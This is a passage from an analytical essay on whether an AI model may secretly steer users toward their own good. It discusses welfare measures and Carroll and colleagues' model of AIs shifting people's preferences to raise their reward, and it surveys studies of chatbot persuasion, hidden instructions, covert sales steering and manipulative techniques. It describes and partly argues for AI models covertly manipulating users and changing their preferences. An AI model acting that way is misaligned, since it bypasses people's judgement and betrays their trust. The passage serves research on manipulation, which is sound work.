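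A defender could define welfare in terms of pleasure and pain, which don't seem to require an uncaused will. This is probably his best reply, but it commits him to a narrow theory of what makes a life go well and leaves him with no objection to the heroin drips if they work. He could instead say that welfare is a rough and partly confused human idea that still refers to something real and important. That is sensible, but he would then need a reason not to say the same about manipulation.

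## How to measure a person's good when the influence changes what they want

Anyone who judges an AI only by outcomes needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. If welfare means getting what one wants, an AI could raise a person's welfare by changing her wants to fit the world, which is often easier than giving her what she originally wanted.

The smoker's case mostly avoids this problem, because she wanted to quit before the messages began and was glad afterwards that she had. Her job is a harder case. Suppose she is a lawyer, and the assistant thinks she would be better off running a guesthouse. At first she rates staying in law (life A) at, say, 6 out of 10 and running a guesthouse (life B) at 4. The assistant influences her for a few months, until she rates A at 3 and B at 9, and she leaves law to run a guesthouse.

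| When she gives the ratings | Life A | Life B | Effect of moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the influence | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| After the influence | 3 | 9 | +6 |

The move harmed her by the earlier ratings and benefited her by the later ones, although nothing about either life has changed. Defining harm as making her worse off than she would otherwise have been leaves open which ratings to use. Comparing the 9 she now gives her life with the 6 she would have given it if the assistant had left her alone yields a gain of 3, but it would yield the same gain if the assistant had left her in her job and talked her into rating her life there 9. A welfarist therefore needs a standard that the influence does not change.

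### Earlier wants and later approval

The obvious way to measure a person's good is by what she wanted before the assistant began to influence her. Jonathan Baron comes close to this standard when he defines manipulation in terms of the goals a person already has. Under this standard, the assistant can't improve its results by changing what she wants, because her new wants don't count.

Unfortunately, judging the move by her old rating also ignores anything she learns. If she had spent a summer at the guesthouse and found that she loved it, the move would still count as bad for her because her old rating was 4. Other people may also have shaped that rating. If her parents spent twenty years talking her into law, it is odd to treat her wants on the day she installed the assistant as the authentic ones.

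Later approval has the opposite fault, because a thorough enough influence produces its own approval. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. Your friends and family have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. Even if they are sincere, you mainly learn from them what you would think once you had changed. *Nudging for Changing Selves* gives a more ordinary example, in which a government nudges someone into adopting a child. He would approve afterwards because he would then greatly value raising that child. Yet by changing his ends, the government would have overstepped its role, which was to help him reach the ends he had.

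The philosopher Richard Pettigrew looks for a test that combines the values a person holds at different times. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* compares a person to a collective of past, present and future selves. The current self decides for all and may give its own values a bit more weight, but it should not ignore the others. If the lawyer's later ratings get a weight of w and her earlier ones 1 − w, moving her is worth 6w − 2(1 − w), or 8w − 2, so the move is good for her whenever w is above 0.25.

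This is a sensible way to think about whether to become a parent, but it works less well when an AI controls what the later self will think. If the assistant could get her to rate law at 0 and the guesthouse at 10, any w above about 0.17 would justify the move. Her earlier objection would matter less the more completely the assistant changed her.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein said they wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that the phrase has two meanings and that the book switches between them.

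On one reading, the criterion applies to people who admit they lack self-control. Thaler once noticed his dinner guests devouring a bowl of cashew nuts and took it away, and they thanked him. The smoker is like those guests. Sugden accepts that it makes sense in such cases but doubts they are common. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight and usually picks cream cake over fruit, why she ignores dietary advice. She might say that she can't resist the cake. But she might just as well say that her fat grandparents lived long lives, that experts keep changing their minds, or that she has no wish to live to a great age. Even if these are poor reasons, Jane is not acting against her own judgement.

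On the other reading, the phrase refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden calls these latent preferences, and objects that nobody has an independent way to tell which choices are errors. Thaler and Sunstein cite the health risks of obesity and infer that many obese people must be choosing badly. In effect, they present the experts' view of what is good for people as the people's own. An AI could do the same on a larger scale. An assistant convinced that the guesthouse would be good for the lawyer could classify each of her reasons for staying in law as a bias, then report that without those biases she would want to leave.

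Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that he and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism, and that problems of self-control are common. He surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had such a problem. In a rejoinder, Sugden (2017) points out that Sunstein's question began by telling people that many others believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people choose to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week.

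Their disagreement about preferences that a nudge creates matters more for AI. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary prefers whichever health plan is the default, cheap or expensive, and will judge herself better off with it. Sunstein is uneasy about this, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. He concludes that such cases require some kind of direct inquiry into welfare. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, likewise find that the criterion gives no single answer for life-changing choices, since people may be happy whichever way they choose.

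But we can't study welfare directly without an account of what it is. Sunstein originally held that welfare is the goal and that people's own judgements are a good, if imperfect, test of it. That test is useless when an AI can produce the judgements, which is when we would most want to check what the AI had done.

Sugden also doubts that later approval is stable. Thomas, another of Sunstein's examples, agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. If he then reads a website that stresses the operation's risks, he may wish he had refused. Thomas's judgement varies with how people describe his options, so we can't use it to decide which description to give him. An AI might make approval more stable without making it better evidence of a person's good. An assistant that talked to the former lawyer every day could go on describing the guesthouse favourably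 for years, and she might never wish she had stayed a lawyer.

### Ideal reflection, pleasure and lists of goods

Another possible standard is what the lawyer would want after ideal reflection. In a 2004 version of this standard, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that nobody can get into such a state of mind. Since we can't ask the ideal lawyer what she wants, we have to rely on a prediction, which may well be the assistant's.

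*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers using ideal reflection to define manipulation. An AI would be counselling a person if it pushed her towards the conclusions she would reach with infinite time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulating her if it pushed her away from them. By this definition, if the smoker in version C would quit after ideal reflection, the assistant was counselling her even when it frightened her late at night. Ideal reflection may also lead to more than one conclusion. The lawyer might end up with different views depending on whether she heard first from contented innkeepers or from bankrupt ones, and someone would have to choose the order.

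Pleasure doesn't depend on what a person wants or approves of, so if the guesthouse is miserable, the assistant can't make it a success by persuading her to value misery. But it can change what she enjoys, or produce pleasure in a way unconnected to her life, such as the heroin drips that Byrnes wants to rule out. He grants that a future of pure bliss would not be the worst possible, though he thinks we should aim higher. A hedonist might be content with that future, but most people who hoped an AI would look after their good would feel that the AI had misunderstood them.

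An objective list avoids both problems by naming things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement. It gives a clear answer about smoking, but a much less clear one about the lawyer, who might achieve more in law and have more friends by the sea, unless someone decides how much each item is worth. Someone also has to write the list, and a person who cared about nothing on it could count as flourishing while hating her life. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to avoid this by measuring well-being by both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. But an AI can still raise the second part by changing what people want.

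A list can also be influenced, because the people who write it may be talking to AI systems too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shift lasted for 14 days. A committee that consulted such a chatbot while deciding what makes a life go well might adopt the list the chatbot argued for.

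### When an AI can change the score

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically, starting from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the result. Most methods of training AI to follow human preferences treat this function as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let it depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods, and let the AI's actions change that state.

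In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. At first, Bob rates a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. If he sees some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and changes those ratings to 100 and −100. Over three steps, his original ratings total −300 for constant conspiracy theories and 30 for none. His ratings as a conspiracy theorist total 300 and −300. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by both sets of ratings, and they call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

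Suppose the AI aims for the highest total rating, with each step rated by Bob as he is at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores -100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. Leaving him alone scores only 30 in total, so the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change. If the person would give higher average ratings after the change than she ever could without it, an AI with this aim will make the change, provided it looks far enough ahead. The lawyer's case fits this pattern, because enough years that she rates at 9 will make up for any bad start.

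They compare eight aims that such an AI might have.

| Aim | Ratings that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | It can lock in bad values or make her later self miserable |
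| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had over time without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the AI can't plan |
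| Privileged reward | One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Some of these aims resemble ones already in use. Video recommendation systems that learn from each click come close to real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

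Even under initial reward, an AI can change what people want as a side effect. This option looks safest because the AI gains nothing from such changes. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he comes to hate the life. The AI keeps encouraging him to write because he originally wanted to write poems.

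ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of ratings the person could come to have, and it then rules out any policy that another permitted one improves on. It would rule out the guesthouse, which scores worse than doing nothing under the lawyer's earlier ratings. Oddly, the rule becomes more restrictive as the AI becomes more persuasive. If the assistant could make the smoker adore cigarettes, the ratings she would then have would count too, and they might rule out even honest help with quitting.

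Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she exercises, feels energetic and is glad that it did. Many people would approve of the nudge, though they would not want the AI to convert Bob. Since the two problems are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the ratings can give different answers for them.

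The example shows that ratings are not enough. We also need facts about what is good for people or about how they came to want it. The example doesn't establish that the difference between Diana and Bob must lie in the method, as a critic of manipulation might conclude, because someone who holds an objective list theory of well-being can explain it by saying that exercise is good for Diana and false beliefs are bad for Bob.

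### Which changes are legitimate

Later proposals mostly add facts about how people came to want things. Kanwal and Tran complain that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard some influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They would have an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
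- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, she should still support what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape what she wants.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

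Reflective endorsement has the same difficulty as before, because the former lawyer looks back with the preferences the assistant gave her. Bounded influence is more useful here. Her ratings moved by 3 points for law and 5 for the guesthouse, a total of 8, so a limit below 8 would have stopped the assistant. But it would also have stopped an assistant that suggested a trial summer by the sea and moved her ratings by the same amount. The limit measures only how much her preferences changed, while the objection to secret steering is mostly about the way they were changed.

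Epistemic integrity comes closest to that objection. It would rule out the late-night messages if they led the smoker to overestimate her risk of dying soon. But it might permit them if they frightened her without changing any of her beliefs, and it would permit a stream of accurate but one-sided facts that left her no more mistaken than before.

Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their limits are the only correct ones. They also admit that how a person would have developed without the AI is a poor baseline when that development already includes something harmful, such as addiction. For a smoker, staying close to the baseline means continuing to smoke. To count quitting as an improvement, the AI's designers need a view about what is good for her, but the limits were supposed to help them avoid relying on one.

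In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target for general-purpose assistants, partly because preferences change. They propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Because these standards govern conduct, they could forbid secret steering outright, without first establishing whether it leaves the person better off.

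People who study actual conversations also look at how a change came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, has rules for deciding when a user has adopted values from an AI. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents her own values. The first two conditions concern how she changed her mind. The third is a form of later approval, which a skilful manipulator could produce. Without the first two, the test would count any change she was happy with as genuine learning.

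### Whether outcomes are still enough

In several of these fixes, and in Abram Demski's idea of a legitimate change of mind, which preferences count depends on how people acquired them. This looks like a concession that outcomes are not enough, and opponents of the welfare-only view might welcome it.

However, this concession doesn't commit a welfarist to saying that the assistant wronged the former lawyer. He can ignore her rating of 9 because of how the assistant produced it, just as a nurse ignores a reading from a thermometer that has been lying on a radiator. He uses the method as evidence about which ratings to trust, and then judges only by how well her life goes. The welfarist can still approve of the secret messages in version C, because the smoker wanted to quit before the assistant did anything.

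But to discard the lawyer's later ratings, he needs to distinguish good ways of changing her mind from bad ones, and the argument from lost parity holds that a superior AI would make that distinction meaningless. If the argument is right, he can't say which of her ratings to trust, and so can't say whether she is better off. Someone who accepts it therefore can't measure welfare by preferences and then discard those that came from manipulation. They could instead measure welfare by pleasure, which would count the pleasure of a heroin drip as a benefit, or by an objective list, which would let an AI override what a woman wants from her life whenever the list ranks something else higher.

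## What studies show about AI influence and people's welfare

A welfarist who has settled how to measure a person's good still needs to know three things before recommending that an AI manipulate her: whether the AI can change what she does, whether it is right about what would be good for her, and whether she would end up better off than with honest help. Since 2025, researchers have learned a great deal about how well AI changes minds, but much less about the rest of these questions.

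### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. The table gives each human group's effect in points, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

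| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice, long careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, using the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

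No individual human did better than the AI's average. Coaching that showed the debaters what the AI would have said in their place did not reliably make them more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and the AI each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had spent several years raising money for. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

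These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Someone who quits smoking has to stay off cigarettes for years, so an assistant that relied on this kind of influence might have to keep influencing them for as long.

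### Persuading with facts

The researchers had told the AI to persuade with information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit).

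An AI that can beat champion debaters by giving evidence has less need to frighten people, which seems favorable to the agency view because that view allows persuasion with facts. But the claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did (R² = 0.75), and people were hardly more likely to suspect their conversation partner of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate.

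Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Someone who holds the agency view would judge these very differently. A person who weighs each claim is responding to reasons, even if some of the claims are false. But if the length of the list persuades her, an AI that writes long lists for that purpose is bypassing her judgement, even if every claim is true. The experiments can't show which of these happened. The AI's effects lasted at least as well as the human persuaders', which is some evidence that people had thought about what they read, since opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster.

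In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better at persuading people of the truth than of falsehoods. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. People also thought the AI gave better arguments when it promoted the conspiracy. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

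The researchers then told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments. Its plainly false claims in favour of conspiracies dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. It now raised belief in them by only 4.6 points, but could still lower it by 11.0 points.

This result should interest welfarists as well as their critics. In the earlier example of the woman's job, open persuasion did well because she accepted more good advice than bad. Requiring an AI to argue accurately seems to produce the same pattern, because it makes the AI less persuasive mainly when the AI is wrong. An AI that may say whatever works does not have this limit.

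### From opinions to actions

The smoker already believed that she ought to quit, so experiments on changing people's opinions may be a poor guide to her case. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both actions and opinions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the smoker is in a similar position.

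The second experiment compared eight strategies among all participants, whether or not they already supported the cause. Information about the issue was the least effective, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others, including emotional appeals and anticipated regret, raised it by 23.7. If smokers respond the same way, an assistant that used emotion would get somewhat more of them to quit than one that only gave evidence. That is probably the best support these experiments offer for anything like version C. But signing a petition takes a few minutes, and the gap between the strategies was modest. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, nearly as much as the combined strategy, and an assistant could offer that help openly.

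The assistant in version C is supposed to get its power from knowing the woman well. So far, knowing about the person they are talking to seems to have made AI systems only a little more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier project with over 76,000 participants, 19 AI models and more than 700 political issues. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that tailoring arguments to the individual made only a small difference in that project, but also cites a study in which messages matched to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), developers can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive ones. A system could therefore become highly persuasive without becoming a better judge of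 what is good for anyone. People who make the argument from lost parity tend to treat persuasiveness and good judgment as a single superior ability.

One small laboratory experiment resembled the late-night messages more closely. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people gave a chatbot an average persuasiveness rating of 3.75 when it secretly adapted to signals from their bodies, and 2.33 when it did not. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33, too small to be reliable. These ratings don't show that the chatbot changed anyone's mind.

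### When people do not know what the AI is doing

A chatbot can be much more persuasive when people don't know what it has been instructed to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot, which used facts to argue for a policy and had instructions not to reveal that goal. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points among people who received no warning and 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent label saying that it was an AI, but only 6.3 points among people who had read its instructions.

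A warning that an adviser has orders to hide its aims could also lead people to reject good arguments, so the half of the effect that was lost may not all have been manipulation, and the half that remained may not all have been honest persuasion. People who had read the instructions found the conversation somewhat more manipulative than the others did, by 0.62 on a seven-point scale, yet they wrote slightly more messages than people who had received no warning. Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test is based on how people would react if they knew what was going on. By that test, this chatbot was manipulative, though not extremely so.

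In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied steering towards a purchase by asking 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was instructed to push them, 61.2% did, and most people did not notice. A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%, which was not a reliable difference. Secrecy therefore gained the chatbot little or nothing in this study, perhaps because the label revealed which books it favoured but not how it argued for them. The best predictor of success was making the alternatives less appealing, either by adding caveats or by describing them flatly.

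The researchers also told some chatbots to hide that they were trying to persuade users. Those chatbots were harder to detect but less effective, and 40.7% of their users chose a sponsored book. In the job example, covert steering always worked. If it worked less than about two-thirds of the time, it would do less good than open persuasion, even if the AI were right 95% of the time and before counting any loss of trust.

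People the chatbot had steered were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the steering, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points. A welfarist might conclude that the steering did little damage, though the chatbot was promoting books picked at random rather than to suit the reader, and the sales pitch itself may have created the wish to keep the book.

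Some researchers have deceived people for a good purpose. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human, such as a journalist. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those told the truth and by 13.8 among those deceived. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases, so the lie nearly doubled the benefit. However, the researchers left out 87 people who had doubted that they were talking to a human. If those people were also harder to persuade, leaving them out made the lie look more effective than it was.

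Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no such advantage. Their 955 participants talked to a chatbot described to them as either an AI or an expert, and belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points under either description. To explain the difference, Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, and that they have become warier of AI. Whatever the reason, a welfarist can't assume that a well-meant deception will work better than the truth.

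### Manipulation and its effects

In the experiments described so far, the AI mostly used arguments, whether or not it was honest about its purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examines techniques that most people would recognise as manipulative. It reports nine studies, run for Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favour one side and, for some participants, to use manipulative techniques. A comparison group instead read cards that made a one-sided case.

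The researchers measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the AI's replies contain at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs as the AI intends or take the action it promotes, compared with people who read the cards. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one technique when the AI had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal.

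The extra manipulation often made no difference. On policy, the AI had more effect than the cards on most measures, but it did no better when instructed to manipulate. On investments and supplements, those instructions helped it change some beliefs but did not reliably change what people did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. This is only a correlation, and the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting, but it doesn't support the idea that fear is an especially powerful tool for an AI.

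The evaluation can't show whether manipulation ever does people good. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as harmful by definition, because on their account it always undermines a person's ability to deliberate. They call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, a bad result for the person. Process harm is close to what the agency view calls a wrong. For outcome harm, they use a rough measure, counting any change in the direction the AI was pushing. The investments and supplements were invented, so there was no fact about which choice would have left anyone better off. Someone frightened into a sensible decision would count towards both kinds of harm. Counting this way is reasonable for a company checking whether its model is dangerous, but it would make versions C and D look the same.

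### Whether people end up better off

The best evidence on welfare comes from advice given openly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had also picked up some suggestions.

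The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including ones on depression, anxiety and mood, into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had talked about hobbies. The difference was no longer detectable at the follow-up. People who followed the AI's advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. This may only be because people who are ready to act on advice are also more likely to feel better.

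So an AI can change what people do without making them measurably happier. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to justify steering people by its results, but the trial tested a single conversation with a model released in 2024 and followed people for only three weeks. A woman who threw away her cigarettes on the first day might well feel worse three weeks later and still live ten years longer. Judged by how people felt after three weeks, even giving them honest evidence, as version A did, could look like a failure.

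The trial also casts some doubt on Mill's claim that people can sort good advice from bad. More than 60% of people followed the AI's advice even when a lot was at stake. The researchers did not test whether people rejected bad advice, but people in the debate experiments were poor at spotting false claims. If they are equally poor at spotting bad advice, letting them decide protects them less than was assumed in the job example. This would strengthen the case for letting a reliable AI steer people, but it would also make an unreliable AI more dangerous, even one that only gave advice.

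Little is known about whether current systems are reliable in this sense. Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the AI's messages, and the researchers' safeguards blocked those messages, but harmless advice can still be wrong. In the job example, covert steering did more good than persuasion only if the assistant was right more than about 86% of the time. None of these experiments measured how often an AI is right about what a person should do with her life.

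Developers have also built chatbots to improve people's well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish among American college students. The app's chatbot recommends coping strategies drawn from research. The researchers looked for both gains in well-being and protection against declines. Detecting that protection requires a control group, because an app can help students during a stressful term even if they feel no better at the end. Luettgau and colleagues say that conversations with AI often improve people's mood for a while, but that researchers have not agreed on the long-term effects of mental health chatbots. People who open a well-being app have asked for help, so even an excellent result would support something like version B and not the secret messages.

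Most of this research also involves a single conversation, while the smoker talks to her assistant every day. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful people found it, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on how much information it had about them. In a pilot, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and the researchers had to change its instructions to stop this. An assistant could come to behave something like version C without anyone planning it.

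### The missing comparison

The experiments differ in what the researchers kept from people, and so in how closely they resemble version C.

| Study | What people did not know | Where the AI steered them | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Nothing about the advice | Towards dealing with their own problem | 2–3 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on expert persuaders | Whether their partner was an AI | Towards a policy or a charity | 4.5–10 months |
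| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's instructions, in two of three groups | Towards a policy | After the conversation |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the AI was pushing, in most groups | Towards books chosen at random | After disclosure |
| Akbulut and colleagues, on manipulation | The AI's goal | Towards one side of a policy, investment or supplement choice | After the conversation |
| Costello and colleagues | That some of the AI's claims were false | Towards or away from a conspiracy theory | After correction |
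| Ballot and colleagues, Boissin and colleagues | That their partner was an AI, in some groups | Away from a dubious belief | After the conversation |

Only the experiments in the last row compared honesty with deception for the same goal, one most people would call good. The deception was about who was speaking, and the chatbot still relied on arguments. None of these experiments did all three of the following: compare open and covert ways of helping people do something that would benefit them, follow them long enough to see whether they did benefit, and then tell them what had happened.

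A trial could recruit smokers who want to quit and randomly assign them to honest evidence, reminders they have agreed to, secretly timed messages or no help. A year later, the researchers would use breath tests to check who had stopped, and would compare the groups' well-being. They would then reveal the methods and ask people whether they objected and whether they still trusted the AI assistant. If 20% quit with evidence and 25% with secretly timed messages, the trial would need about 1,100 smokers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

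Disclosure need not leave people worse informed than they began. When Costello and colleagues told people that the AI had misled them and corrected its false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below where it had started. Consent is a harder problem. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and a trial of secret messages to smokers would presumably need similar permission. The trial could still measure how the messages affected the smokers' health, but people who had accepted in advance that they might be influenced in ways they didn't know about might object less afterwards than the woman in version C, whom nobody had asked.

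## What each view asks of an AI built to steer users toward their own good

Nobody has run a trial like that yet, but companies already have to decide how their assistants will treat a user who keeps putting off quitting. Suppose a developer is choosing between five designs for the smoker's assistant.

- **Answer-only.** The assistant answers her questions about smoking honestly and never raises the subject itself.
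- **Honest advice.** It raises the subject, tells her what it expects to happen if she goes on smoking, and drops the matter if she asks.
- **Open steering.** It sends emotional reminders at the hours when they work best, labels each one as an attempt to get her to quit, and stops if she presses an off switch. It is on unless she turns it off.
- **Pre-agreed covert steering.** When she installed it, she agreed that it could influence her towards better health without telling her when or how. It now sends the late-night messages.
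- **Secret steering.** It sends the same messages without ever having asked. This is version C.

| Design | Welfare-only view | Agency view | Rights view | Power view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Too little, if advice would get her to quit sooner | Not manipulative, but poor help for someone who never asks | No wrong, unless it owed her a warning | Little to object to while the company can't quietly change the design |
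| Honest advice | Good, and best if the AI often misjudges people's good | Best, if it aims at her understanding | No wrong, if it stops when asked | Acceptable if outsiders can check that it only advises |
| Open steering | Good, if the reminders help more than they distress | Disputed: she knows about it, but it may still work by exaggerated fear | Usually acceptable, more clearly so if she chose it | Acceptable if the off switch works and she can leave |
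| Pre-agreed covert steering | Acceptable if the AI is reliable; her consent is evidence that it will help | Disputed: she agreed to be steered, but not to each step | Acceptable within the limits of what she agreed to | Objectionable unless she can inspect it and end it |
| Secret steering | Disputed: right if nothing else would do more good, but a firm rule may forbid it | Pro tanto wrong, though mildly, since she wanted to quit | Disputed: wrong only if it infringes another right | Objectionable even if it works |

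### The disputed verdicts

Welfarists disagree about secret steering because some judge each act by its results and others judge by a rule. The developer has to set a policy for many users at once and can't check each decision. No experiment has yet shown that secret steering leaves people better off than honest help. A cautious welfarist would therefore probably choose honest advice for now, and change her mind if the evidence changed.

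Whether open steering manipulates the woman depends on the definition of manipulation. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that the definition a developer picks also determines what the developer has to build. Klenk thinks a label on each reminder doesn't solve the problem, though it would if manipulation were simply hidden influence. A house buyer may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies and still be swayed by it. Defining manipulation as hidden influence also tends to leave the victim responsible for spotting it.

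One of Klenk's test cases is a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." On Klenk's account, this is manipulative if the system chose shame because it works rather than to show the user a reason. The same test applies to the smoker's reminders. A photograph of her daughter can bring to mind a reason she already has, while a message designed to make her feel worthless probably can't. Klenk observes that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, so the developer can't tell the difference just by reading the messages. Someone would have to examine how the system selects them.

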